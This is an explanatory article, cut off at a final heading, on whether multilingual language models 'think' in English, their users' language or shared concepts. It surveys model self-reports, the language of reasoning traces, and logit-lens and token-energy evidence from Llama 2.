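# Which language do language models think in? What they say and what their internals show

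## What the claims mean and how a model handles several languages

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Developers train them on very large collections of text, most of which are mainly in English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training text for Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, was 89.70 per cent English, 0.17 per cent German and 0.13 per cent Chinese. The whole collection held two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the Chinese share still came to 2.6 billion tokens, and Llama 2 handles Chinese reasonably well. It is less obvious how the model gets from a Chinese question to a Chinese answer. It might work in Chinese, go by way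 of English, or do something that isn't properly described as being in a language.

When asked which language they think in, models give four kinds of answer. Some say they think in the language the user is using (the *same-language claim*). Others say they translate into English, think there and translate back (the *translation claim*), or that they think in concepts that belong to no particular language (the *shared-concept claim*). Some say they think only in numbers, not in any language (the *no-language claim*). People make the same claims about models. Wendler and colleagues cite a 2023 article according to which the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment" into Estonian. Jill Walker Rettberg, in the blog post *Do language models think in English?*, remarks that a model which turns every token into a list of coordinates "doesn't exactly have a language".

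Nobody appears to have systematically measured how often a given model makes each claim, or whether that frequency changes with the language of the question. The evidence about what models say is anecdotal, and few of the anecdotes include the date, the model's name and the exact prompt.

The nearest case is a conversation that Mann and Gregory, in *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?* (2024), held with an OpenAI model closely related to the one behind the first ChatGPT. Asked about inner speech, the model replied that it had it and that it consisted of "abstractions and logical thoughts". That sounds like the shared-concept claim. But when they next asked what it had last said to itself, it replied with an English sentence, "What is the best way to solve this problem?" Mann and Gregory also set tasks that a person would solve by talking silently, such as finding the last word of the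 second line of "Jingle Bells". The model answered "Bells" (the word is "sleigh"). Mann and Gregory had thought inner speech in a chatbot extremely unlikely before the conversation, and they still thought so afterwards.

A second anecdote is about ease of reading more than thinking. On 13 November 2023, the Japanese financial translator who writes the blog A Translator's Ledger (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it found English or Japanese easier to read and told it to be honest. ChatGPT replied that it is "generally easier for me to read and understand English" and gave as its first reason the larger volume of English training data. That may well be right, but anybody who had read about ChatGPT would have guessed the same.

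### From a prompt to the next word

Following one prompt through a model helps show what such replies could accurately describe. Wendler and colleagues wrote a prompt that lists four French words with their Chinese translations ("vertu" with 德, "siège" with 座, "neige" with 雪, "montagne" with 山). It then gives a fifth French word, "fleur", and ends just after the opening quotation mark of the Chinese translation. The correct continuation is 花, "flower". The prompt contains no English words.

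Before the network processes text, a separate program splits it into *tokens*. In Llama 2, these come from a vocabulary of 32,000 whole words, word fragments, single characters and punctuation marks. All languages share this vocabulary, and its entries have no language labels. Some entries belong to more than one language. For example, "an" is an article in English, a preposition in German and the word for "year" in French.

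The network then looks up a list of numbers for each token, 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 and 8,192 in the largest. From here until the very end it works on these lists alone. The list that a model holds at one text position after a given layer is a *hidden state*; researchers also call it an activation. A *layer* is one round of updating, and the smallest Llama 2 has 32 of them, the largest 80. In each round the model adds something to every hidden state:

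h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + fⱼ( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

Here h(i, j) is the hidden state at position i after layer j, and fⱼ is the function that layer learned in training. Its inputs are the hidden states at position i and every earlier position. In the flower prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last position, where the token is only a quotation mark. The information it needs to answer (that the word is "fleur", that the right-hand column is Chinese) therefore has to be passed there from earlier positions, layer by layer.

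The *unembedding* follows the last layer. The model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix U, which has one row for each vocabulary entry, to get a score z(t) for every token t. It then converts the scores to probabilities, with the probability of t proportional to exp(z(t)). If all goes well, 花 gets the highest probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred passes.

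If a model does translate into English, it learned to do so during training, because no programmer wrote a translation step. Researchers have to find where in the functions fⱼ the translation happens.

It is hard to tell what language a hidden state is in. A token corresponds to a string of characters that one can look up in a dictionary, but a hidden state in the smallest Llama 2 is a list of 4,096 numbers. Any hidden state can be scored against words from every language, since U has a row for "flower" and a row for 花. To call a state English, a researcher needs a *probe*, a procedure that maps states to words or to languages, and the result depends on the procedure. The simplest probe, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to a middle layer's state as if it came from the last layer. On the flower prompt, it produces the English "flower" before 花. Researchers use *latent language* for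 the language that a probe assigns to hidden states, which may differ from the language of the prompt or the reply. Wendler and colleagues call it an open problem to tell whether such lists of numbers correspond to English, Estonian, Chinese or no language at all.

Probes don't always find that a model's latent language is English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) examined two models trained heavily on Japanese: Swallow, an existing model trained further on Japanese, and LLM-jp, which learned Japanese and English together from the start. With Japanese input, both had Japanese as their latent language. With French or Chinese input, which neither had seen much of in training, each showed two latent languages, and in Swallow English was the more probable. So the "English" in the translation claim is best read as whichever language or languages dominated a model's training. The reply "I think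 in English" could be right for one model and wrong for another with the same abilities.

### Three senses of "thinking in a language"

There is a further source of confusion, which has nothing to do with probes. People use "thinks in Chinese" for at least three things.

The claim that a model thinks in a certain language can refer to the language of its reply, which usually matches the prompt. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) describes an exception, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English. The user had written in low spirits at three in the morning, with a glass of vodka at hand. Anthropic's researchers had a tool that describes hidden states in plain words. According to its descriptions, the model was fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian at every token leading up to the reply, and before the vodka was mentioned.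 The reply's language is a result of the internal computation, but it is weak evidence about the form that computation took. A model that thinks in English but wrongly guesses that its user's first language is Russian will look, from outside, like a model thinking in Russian.

Another sense is the language of the *written reasoning*, the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer, often called its chain of thought. In January 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported that o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, sometimes switched to Chinese or Persian partway through an English question. Slashdot repeated the story under the headline *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes*, which shows how easily this sense is confused with the others. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that the model does not know that languages are different: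 "It's all just text to it." *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) separately records the language of the question, the language the model was asked to reason in, and the language it actually reasoned in, which do not always match.

That leaves whatever is language-like in the hidden states. Anthropic's 2026 work on what it calls the J-space distinguishes this from written reasoning. The J-space is a collection of patterns in Claude's hidden states, and Claude can use them to carry a concept without writing it down. Anthropic ties each pattern to a particular word, so the method always returns words, and researchers still have to interpret what it means when one of them is English.

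Suppose a user asks a reasoning model a question in French, and the model reasons in English and answers in French. "I think in French" is then true of the reply, false of the written reasoning and so far undecided for the hidden states. Anyone with the text can check the reply and the reasoning by reading them, so the four claims are mainly worth debating as claims about the hidden states.

### What each claim predicts

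*Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies ChatGPT using a classification of bilingual people borrowed from linguistics. *Compound* bilinguals, typically people who learned both languages from birth, have one set of mental representations that serves both. *Coordinate* bilinguals have a separate set for each language. *Subordinate* bilinguals have one set, tied to their dominant language, and translate the other language into the dominant one and back. Applied to language models, these three types are very nearly the shared-concept, same-language and translation claims, in that order.

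The classification gives predictions about behaviour. Zhang and colleagues call a task *translation equivariant* if translating the question and then solving it gives the same result as solving it and then translating the answer. With g for translating and f for solving, g(f(x)) = f(g(x)). Arithmetic is like this. Spotting puns is not, because "Astronauts work in a nice atmosphere" may be a pun in English and a plain remark in another language. A compound model should give the same answers to equivariant questions in every language. A coordinate model may reason differently in each. A subordinate model should lose some quality in translation and give much the same answer about a pun in every language, since it always ends up judging the English sentence.

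Zhang and colleagues took fifty questions each from sets on mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge and had them translated into five languages. They asked ChatGPT each question five times and kept the most common answer. On common sense, ChatGPT scored 68 per cent in English and between 48 and 58 per cent in the other languages. On factual questions, it scored 96 per cent in English and French, 80 in Japanese and 68 in Chinese. They took this as evidence against compound bilingualism and concluded that ChatGPT showed a mixture of the coordinate and subordinate kinds.

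The numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion. With fifty questions, a ten-point gap is five answers. A model with a single shared core would also show these gaps if it read Chinese less well than English, or had trouble matching the Chinese form of a name to the person it had learned about. Zhang and colleagues also compared the explanations that ChatGPT gave for its answers in different languages. They assumed that an explanation gives a partial view of the model's reasoning, but that assumption is in doubt when a model describes its own thinking.

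Hidden states allow sharper tests, which rely on features and interventions. A *feature* is a direction in the hidden states, found by training a kind of dictionary on them, that is active for one recognisable property or concept. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a hidden state, made to see whether the output changes. Researchers need both because finding something in a hidden state does not show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, notes that features describe hidden states in isolation, and that explaining behaviour also requires tracing how the network's components act on one another across layers.

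| Claim | What the hidden states should show | What interventions should do |
|---|---|---|
| Same-language | Words and features of the prompt's language in every layer; little overlap between the French and Chinese versions of one question | Changing English word representations does nothing to a Chinese reply; changing Chinese ones does |
| Translation | An early step out of the prompt's language, English word representations in the middle layers, a late step into the reply's language | Swapping the hidden English word changes the reply, whatever its language, because later layers use it |
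| Shared-concept | The same middle-layer features for the same content in every language, with language-specific ones mainly near the start and the end | Swapping a concept changes the reply in the same way in every language; changing the reply's language leaves the content alone |
| No-language (taken literally) | Numbers | Anything at all |

Actual views tend to be close to one of the rows. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar make a strong claim related to the translation claim. They argue that, whatever the input and output languages, models make their key decisions in a region of the hidden states closest to English. Anthropic considered both the same-language and shared-concept possibilities when it asked whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or whether there is some common core. A model could also fit different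 rows on different tasks or at different depths.

The translation and shared-concept rows are harder to tell apart than they look. Suppose Llama 2's representation of a flower lies near the English word "flower" because most of the training text was English. A probe that returns the nearest word will then return "flower", and swapping "flower" for "tree" inside the model will change the Chinese reply, just as if the model had translated. One possible test is whether the model keeps distinctions that English lacks. French distinguishes a *fleuve*, which runs to the sea, from a *rivière*, which runs into another river, but English calls both "river". A model that passed through the English word would tend to lose the difference, whereas one that passed through a concept biased towards English could keep it. Wendler and colleagues lean towards the second description for Llama 2, in which the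 middle layers contain a *concept space* biased towards English, a region of states that encode meanings more than words.

The claim in the bottom row, "I think only in numbers," is empty because every hidden state in every language model is a list of numbers. It is true of a model that routes everything through English, of one that keeps its languages apart, and of one with a shared core. A Chinese novel stored on a laptop is also nothing but numbers, and it is still in Chinese. Rettberg remarks in her post that a model does not exactly have a language, then reports Schut and colleagues' evidence that models go by way of English. The two statements are compatible because the first, taken literally, excludes so little. On a stronger reading, the no-language claim means that middle-layer states are no closer to the words of one language than to those of another. That reading could be false,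 and the English words that turn up inside Llama 2 are evidence against it.

### True reports and introspective ones

A *self-report* is a model's statement about itself, whatever produced it. All four claims are self-reports when a model makes them. A self-report is *introspective* if the internal state it describes helped to cause it, so that the report does not come only from what the model has read about systems like itself. A self-report can therefore be true without being introspective. If Llama 2 answered "I lean on English inside", the evidence from its middle layers suggests the answer would be roughly right, but it could still come entirely from training text in which people say this about language models.

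A chatbot can easily make the translation claim without introspecting, as an exchange on the blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As shows. The blogger gave ChatGPT-4 the paper by Wendler and colleagues and asked for a plain summary. The summary compared Llama 2 to a language app that "first thinks of the English equivalent of the word" and then finds the French one. This is the translation claim almost word for word, and ChatGPT-4 produced it by summarizing a document. The summary also oversimplifies the paper, which argues against the idea that the model first translates into English and then starts again from there.

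Researchers have long used people's reports of their own thoughts as evidence. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives the example that if someone says they are thinking about dogs, we usually believe them, though it notes that psychologists have sometimes found such reports unreliable. There is less reason to trust a language model's reports. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains an answer in a further pass through the network, which starts from the answer already given. That pass may never use whatever produced the answer, and may produce a plausible but invented explanation instead. More transcripts can't settle whether this happened, because when an explanation leaves out a known cause, the explaining pass may have ignored that cause or used it without naming it, and the text looks the same in both cases.

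The equation for the layers does allow a model to use information from its earlier processing. Each layer can take in the hidden states that the layer just below it produced at earlier positions. When a user asks which language the model used for the "fleur" question a moment ago, the middle-layer states from that question are therefore still available, though experiments have to determine whether the model uses them. If a conversation opens with "Which language do you think in?", the model has processed only that message, so anything general in its reply has to come from training.

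A model that knows itself better than others do isn't necessarily introspecting, either. Several groups have trained models to describe hidden states and found that a model explains its own better than another model can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this is due to architecture, because a model already works in its own space of hidden states, while an outside model first has to learn to align with it. If so, a model would have this advantage even without any special way of looking inward.

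*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a lightweight notion on which a model can introspect by reasoning its way to a self-report, in visible text or in a monologue the user never sees. This notion would count some reports that the stricter reading excludes, but it is doubtful that it should count "most of my training text was English, so I probably think in English". That reasoning starts from facts any outsider can look up, and it would be the same in a model whose middle layers worked in Japanese.

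## The language of a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model marks the start and end of its written reasoning with special markers, so anyone can extract this text from an open model's output and run a language detector on it. The claim "I think in the language you are using" was false of this text for most of the models that researchers checked in 2025 and 2026.

### What models write by default

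Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that supports 201 languages but learned to reason only from English examples. They measured how often it reasoned mainly in the language of a non-English prompt. The rate was 0.2 per cent on hard mathematics, 8 per cent on everyday physical common sense, 15 per cent on open-ended writing and 31 per cent on grade-school arithmetic. Adding the sentence "Think in the same language as the prompt." barely helped, as the rate on hard mathematics stayed at 0.2 per cent and no test went above 34 per cent.

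The figures for Japanese are somewhat higher. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, found Japanese in 33 to 43 per cent of the reasoning traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for Japanese questions, and in 53 to 73 per cent for a version trained further on Japanese text. These rates are probably too high, because Jinnai counted any trace with at least one character of hiragana, a script used only for Japanese. English reasoning that quotes a phrase from the question would count.

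Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, examined the written reasoning of several models on translated competition mathematics and on general-knowledge questions. The reasoning was nearly always in English, even when the model answered in the user's language.

Telling a model which language to reason in often fails too. *When Models Reason in Your Language* reports tests on a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it learned to reason from the larger model's output. Given French competition problems and told to think in French, the distilled model wrote English about 97 per cent of the time. The full R1, with 671 billion parameters, had the same problem with French. Given Japanese problems and told to think in Japanese, the distilled model wrote Chinese 80 per cent of the time and Japanese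 9 per cent. It almost always used Russian when told to. When it didn't use the requested language, it nearly always used English or Chinese, the two languages that dominate its training data.

### Switching partway through

Some models change language in the middle of their reasoning. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, measured this by detecting the language of each line and computing the entropy of the result:

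H = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

Here p(l) is the share of lines in language l. H is zero if every line is in one language, and it grows as the lines spread more evenly over more languages. Wang and colleagues tested models on logic puzzles in six languages and exam questions in fifteen. When the prompt was in English or Chinese, the reasoning mostly stayed in that language. Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese prompts produced more mixing, and one model mixed Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese when prompted in Arabic. H also rose with difficulty. For a 70-billion-parameter distilled R1, it was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics.

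The final answers stayed much closer to the prompt's language. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because training rewards the answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained.

A model prompted in Chinese doesn't always reason entirely in Chinese. According to *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen family, mixed languages in 77.4 per cent of its responses to Chinese mathematics problems, with an average of 7.22 switches per problem. It mixed languages in only 0.6 per cent of its responses to English problems.

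Much of the language mixing is quotation. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a pattern called "quote-and-think" in the model s1-32B, which reasons in English but copies phrases from the non-English question and explains them. Other switches are harder to explain, such as one into Chinese halfway through a calculation written in English. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) describes the mechanisms as still poorly understood.

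### Choosing the language for the model

The most reliable way to control the language without retraining is to write the first words of the reasoning for the model. Researchers translate a phrase such as "By request, I will start thinking in French" into French and put it directly after the marker that opens the reasoning. The model is then much more likely to continue in French.

The table compares results without and with such a phrase. In the "without" condition, the first two models were still instructed to think in the given language, but Qwen3.5-4B was not.

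| Model and test | Reasoning in the intended language (%) | Accuracy or score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 32B, competition mathematics | 46 → 98 | 26 → 17 |
| Distilled R1, 32B, hard science questions | 42 → 97 | 40 → 33 |
| Distilled R1, 32B, grade-school mathematics | 94 → 99 | 70 → 72 |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B, competition mathematics | 33 → 96 | 45 → 30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, hard mathematics | 0.2 → 88 | 40 → 28 |
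| Qwen3.5-4B, open-ended writing | 15 → 93 | 80 → 68 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, following instructions | 31 → 82 | 24 → 34 |

Forcing a model to reason in the prompt's language lowers its accuracy a lot on hard problems and little or not at all on easy ones. Part of the loss comes from the forcing itself. Mofakhami and colleagues found many cases in which Qwen3.5-4B, when forced, repeated itself until it ran out of room. To separate the effect of language from that of forcing, they trained two versions of a 3.35-billion-parameter model on the same material, one with all its reasoning examples in English and one with examples in 45 languages. The second version reasoned in the prompt's language more than 93 per cent of the time on every test. On non-English prompts, it scored at most two or three points below the first on five of the six tests. On hard mathematics, it scored 11.1 per cent, compared with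 18.6 per cent for the first.

Training can also fail to change the language a model reasons in. Jinnai rewarded Qwen3-8B for reasoning in Japanese, but after 15,000 training steps only 6 of 192 samples of its reasoning contained any Japanese. With the same method, the version with extra Japanese training reached 100 per cent Japanese reasoning within a few hundred steps, even on English questions. A model apparently needs to be reasonably good at writing a language before rewards can get it to reason in that language.

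For some prompts, reasoning in a language other than the user's improves accuracy. Wang and colleagues restricted models to tokens from one chosen script while they reasoned. On Hindi logic puzzles, allowing only the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44 to 115 per cent, depending on the model, and allowing only Hindi's own script gave the worst results.

The reasoning language also affects how varied the answers are. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) asked four models open-ended questions in English. They opened the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" in one of fifteen languages, then used a second fixed phrase to return to English for the final answer. On average, at least 98.7 per cent of the non-English reasoning was in the intended language, according to language detection. Each model answered every question fifteen times,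 and Xu and Zhang counted how many answers were really different. On one of their two question sets, Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 different answers out of fifteen when it reasoned in English, 5.4 on average in the other languages, 6.2 in Hebrew, and 6.6 when it used a different language each time. Quality scores fell by one to two points out of a hundred. The gain was smaller on the other question set, and for Qwen3-32B it was almost nothing (27.0 to 27.5 per cent distinct).

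These results count against the idea that written reasoning is only a record of thinking already finished elsewhere. If it were, changing its language should not change the model's accuracy or how varied its answers are.

### A French question worked in English

Suppose a user asks, "Combien des cent premiers entiers positifs sont divisibles par 3, 4 et 5 ?" (how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5). The model writes its reasoning in English but quotes the phrase "divisibles par 3, 4 et 5" in French. It finds that the least common multiple is 60 and the next multiple, 120, is too large, so there is one such number. It then replies in French, "Un seul : 60."

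The same-language claim is true of the reply but not of the working. The translation claim fairly describes the text as a whole, except that the model copies the French phrase and starts calculating without first writing the question in English. The shared-concept and no-language claims are false of the working, which consists of English words and numerals. All four remain open as claims about the hidden states, apart from the empty reading of the no-language claim.

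Many users can't do even the easy part of this check, because some products hide the reasoning or show only a summary. A French summary isn't evidence that the reasoning was in French. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) studies hidden reasoning in leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Users of hosted models often can't write the opening words of the reasoning, so the control method above is mostly available to developers and people running open models.

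### How much of the answer is there before the reasoning ends

If a model has the answer before it writes the steps, some of the work must have happened in the hidden states. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (January 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested for this in eleven languages with distilled R1 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They used 250 grade-school problems and much harder ones from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of an American mathematics competition. A translated opening phrase kept the reasoning in the language of the question.

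They let the model write its full reasoning, cut it off after a certain fraction r of the sentences, and made the model give a number straight away. Let a(r) be the share of problems it gets right at that point, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts is correct. The correct number might already appear in the visible part, in which case the model could simply copy it. So let g(r) be the share of solved problems where this has happened. The latent reasoning score is then

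LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

A high score means the model is often right before the answer appears in its text. On the grade-school problems, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in French and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. In English, French and Chinese, it solved about a fifth of the problems on a single attempt with no written reasoning. On the competition problems, it scored 0.06 in English and 0.04 or less in every other language, so it needed the written steps there.

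Some of the early answers may come from memory, since the grade-school problems are well known. Liu and colleagues took problems that a model had solved without reasoning and changed one number in each. In roughly three cases in ten, the model still gave the old answer. This figure overstates memorization a little, because the old answer was still correct after about a tenth of the edits. When they reworded problems without changing their content, accuracy mostly stayed above 70 per cent, which fits calculation better than recall.

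Liu and colleagues then used the logit lens to rank every vocabulary entry at each layer and noted the position of the correct answer's first token. Within each model, this rank changed through the layers in much the same way in all eleven languages, though the pattern differed between model sizes. Hidden states for well-resourced languages, such as German, were also closer to the English ones than those for Telugu or Swahili were. German's closeness to English held on problems the model got wrong as well as on those it got right, so a shared correct answer doesn't explain it. They took the two results together as a sign of a reasoning pathway centred on English.

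The similar curves are good evidence that the layers do similar work at similar depths whatever language the model is writing in. They are weaker evidence that the model reasons in English. The correct answer is a numeral, the same in every language, so its rank shows when the number becomes available but reveals little about the form of the steps leading to it. A model that translated into English would produce curves like these, and so would one that used concepts shared across languages. Separate French and Chinese routes could also produce them if they ran in parallel through the same layers. The closeness of German to English is similarly ambiguous, because the two languages are related and a shared concept space might well place them near each other.

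### Why the written language does not settle the hidden one

A change in the last few layers can alter the word a model writes without altering much of the computation before it. Jinnai's models may be an example. The logit lens gave similar curves for the model trained to reason in Japanese and for its Japanese-trained relative, which writes in English when given English questions. The curves differed only in the last few layers, where one moved towards English tokens and the other away from them. Jinnai calls this suggestive. The comparison covered only the first token of the reasoning, and the method could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese, which share many characters.

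Wang and colleagues argue for a closer link between a model's written reasoning and its internal processing. When a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 worked on Hindi puzzles, its middle layers yielded mostly Latin-script tokens, and Hindi's own script appeared only near the final layer. As the puzzles got harder, the Latin share rose in both the layers and the written reasoning, with correlations of about 0.9. But those correlations are based on at most seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that both rise with difficulty will correlate. Latin script also doesn't show that the language is English, since French uses the same alphabet.

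Xu and Zhang found that hidden states averaged over a stretch of reasoning fall into different regions for different reasoning languages, at every depth they examined. This resembles the same-language claim, but their finding and the similar curves that Liu and colleagues found can both be true. A hidden state at a French word has to carry information about that word and help predict the next French one, so it will differ from its English counterpart even if the two share everything that matters for the arithmetic.

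A model's written reasoning also becomes part of its input. Once a model has written "the least common multiple is 60", every later pass takes in those English words, so English could appear in the hidden states even if the model would not have used it otherwise. The French-to-Chinese prompt that ends just before the translation of "fleur" avoids this problem because it contains no English and the model answers without writing out any reasoning.

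## English words in the middle layers of Llama models

The "fleur" prompt, where the logit lens shows "flower" before 花, comes from a larger study by Wendler and colleagues. The translation claim had previously been a guess based on training statistics, and their study was the first to check directly whether it holds inside a model.

### What the logit lens computes

Every layer adds to the hidden state h(i, j), so a model with m layers computes its scores for the next token from the state after layer j, everything that the later layers add and the unembedding matrix U:

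z = U · norm( h(i, j) + fⱼ₊₁ + fⱼ₊₂ + … + fₘ )

Here norm is a rescaling step that the model applies just before the unembedding. The logit lens drops the later terms:

lens(i, j) = U · norm( h(i, j) )

It then turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax. This gives a distribution over the vocabulary at every position and layer, showing what the model would predict as the next token if the remaining layers did nothing. The method needs no training.

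Training doesn't guarantee that this will give a sensible word. The unembedding is only applied to the last layer's state, so a model could in principle encode its middle states in a form that only later layers can decode. The lens often works anyway, probably because each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, so a direction that means "flower" near the end tends to mean something similar a few layers earlier. In GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which a blogger introduced the method in 2020, the guesses move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

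The lens works badly in other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and a small version of OPT, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the token the model had read last. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some vocabulary entries over others at nearly every depth. Its average readout differed from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits in most layers (identical distributions would give zero). The same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a very small and a much larger model from one family. A lens that overrated English entries would produce "flower" in the middle layers whatever the model was doing.

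Belrose and colleagues proposed a corrected version, the *tuned lens*, which computes U · norm( Aⱼ h + bⱼ ) with a matrix Aⱼ and an offset bⱼ trained separately for each layer to make its readout match the model's final prediction. The tuned lens is much less biased, but Wendler and colleagues kept the plain lens despite its faults. If a middle state represented "flower" and the final prediction was 花, the training would teach the correction to turn one into the other, and the English would disappear from the readout whether or not the model had used it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses the plain lens more cautiously. It applies the lens only to the last ten layers, since earlier readouts can be poorly calibrated, and treats the results as showing what one can decode from a state, which is weaker than showing what causes the output.

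### The models and the words

Wendler and colleagues tested all three sizes of Llama 2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers.

The figure of 89.70 per cent English comes from Meta, which ran an automatic language identifier over the training text and accepted a label when its score reached 0.5, according to *MEXA* (2024), a study of English-centred models. *Getting More from Less* (2024) reports that another 8.38 per cent of the text was labelled "unknown", including some program code, and 0.16 per cent was labelled French. English therefore made up about 98 per cent of the text that the tool could label, and no other language reached 0.2 per cent of the total. If any widely used multilingual model relies on English internally, we would expect this one to.

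Because some tokens belong to several languages, Wendler and colleagues wrote prompts where the next word is obvious and belongs to one language only. They used three tasks:

- The translation task has the form of the "fleur" prompt.
- In the repetition task, the layout is the same but both columns are in one language, so the model only has to copy the last word.
- In the cloze task, the model fills a gap in a sentence. An English example is 'A "___" is used to play sports like soccer and basketball', with the answer "ball". GPT-4 wrote the sentences in English and the translation service DeepL put them into the other languages. Each prompt shows two solved examples before the one to solve.

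They searched Llama 2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, and found 139, mostly nouns. For 花, the probability of "Chinese" at a given layer is the probability that the lens gives to 花, and the probability of "English" is the one it gives to "flower". The two don't add up to one because the lens also spreads probability over the rest of the vocabulary.

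The researchers also translated the list into German, French and Russian, and dropped every word that starts with the same token as its English counterpart, such as French "photographier" ("photograph"). That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many were several tokens long, so the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. For "flower", the sum includes "flow", "fl" and "f", with and without a space in front. This can overcount, since "f" could also begin "fish", but they applied the same rule to every language.

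### "Flower" before 花

The main translation experiment pooled 353 prompts for translating a German, French or Russian word into Chinese. In all three sizes of Llama 2, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook it and rose steeply over the last five layers. The cloze task gave the same curves.

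When the model was translating "fleur" into Chinese, the lens gave French essentially no probability at any depth. In the repetition task, where a German prompt is entirely in German and the model only has to copy a word, the English word still came up first in the middle layers. This result held for German, French and Russian, and it is hard to reconcile with the same-language claim, at least for Llama 2.

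Wendler and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the lens's readout over tokens rather than languages. This entropy ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to about 15 bits, when all 32,000 tokens are equally likely. When the 70-billion-parameter model translates into Chinese, its 80 layers fall into three phases that differ in entropy and language. The last column of the table shows token energy, which the next part explains.

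| Layers of Llama 2 70B | Entropy of the readout | More probable version of the answer | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, close to uniform | neither | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low, after a slight rebound | Chinese | rises from 20% to 30% |

The lens returns close to nothing below layer 40, then abruptly starts returning the correct answer with high confidence, but in English, which was not the requested language.

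"Do Llamas Work in English?" also maps the hidden states of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as it translates German words into Chinese. The map places hidden states and tokens in two dimensions, based on the distance between them. This distance is −log P, where P is the probability that the logit lens gives the token when applied to the hidden state. English tokens form one cluster and Chinese tokens another, and the states pass through the English cluster on their way to the Chinese one. Since the clusters contain the answers to many different prompts, this suggests that a middle state raises the probability of English words in general, as well as that of the correct English word.

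### What the lens leaves out

The lens's score for a token is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's row in U. Any part of the state at right angles to every row adds nothing to any score, but later layers can still use it. So it would help to know how much of the state the readout reflects before drawing strong conclusions from "flower".

*Token energy* is the measure that Wendler and colleagues devised for this. Writing uₜ for the row of U that belongs to token t, its square is

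E(h)² = average of cos²(h, uₜ) over all tokens t ÷ average of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over all pairs of tokens s, t

The numerator measures how closely the state h aligns with the tokens, and the denominator measures how closely the tokens align with one another. E is zero when h is at right angles to every token and about 1 when h is as close to the tokens as a typical token is.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, E stayed at around 20 per cent up to layer 70. Because the definition uses squares, this means the average squared cosine between a state and the tokens was about a twenty-fifth of the average between tokens. It was about an eleventh after E rose to 30 per cent in the later layers. Most of what a middle state contains has little to do with which word comes next. It may hold the context, the instruction to answer in Chinese, or intermediate results. The lens can't separate these, and Wendler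 and colleagues treat them as noise in their measurements.

The separation isn't perfect. The rows of U span all 8,192 dimensions, so every direction has some effect on the lens's output. But the rows are spread unevenly, with half of their variation in a quarter of the dimensions, so some directions affect the output far less than others.

A state that is poorly aligned with the tokens can still produce a readout of 1 to 2 bits because the scores also depend on length. After rescaling, the states have a length of about 90, and the token rows have a length of about 1.5. A difference of 0.02 between two tokens' cosines with the state therefore changes the difference between their scores by about 2.7. Probabilities grow exponentially with scores, so this makes one token about fifteen times as probable as the other. A state that is only slightly better aligned with "flower" than with 花 can thus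 produce a readout that looks overwhelmingly English.

### A concept space nearer to English

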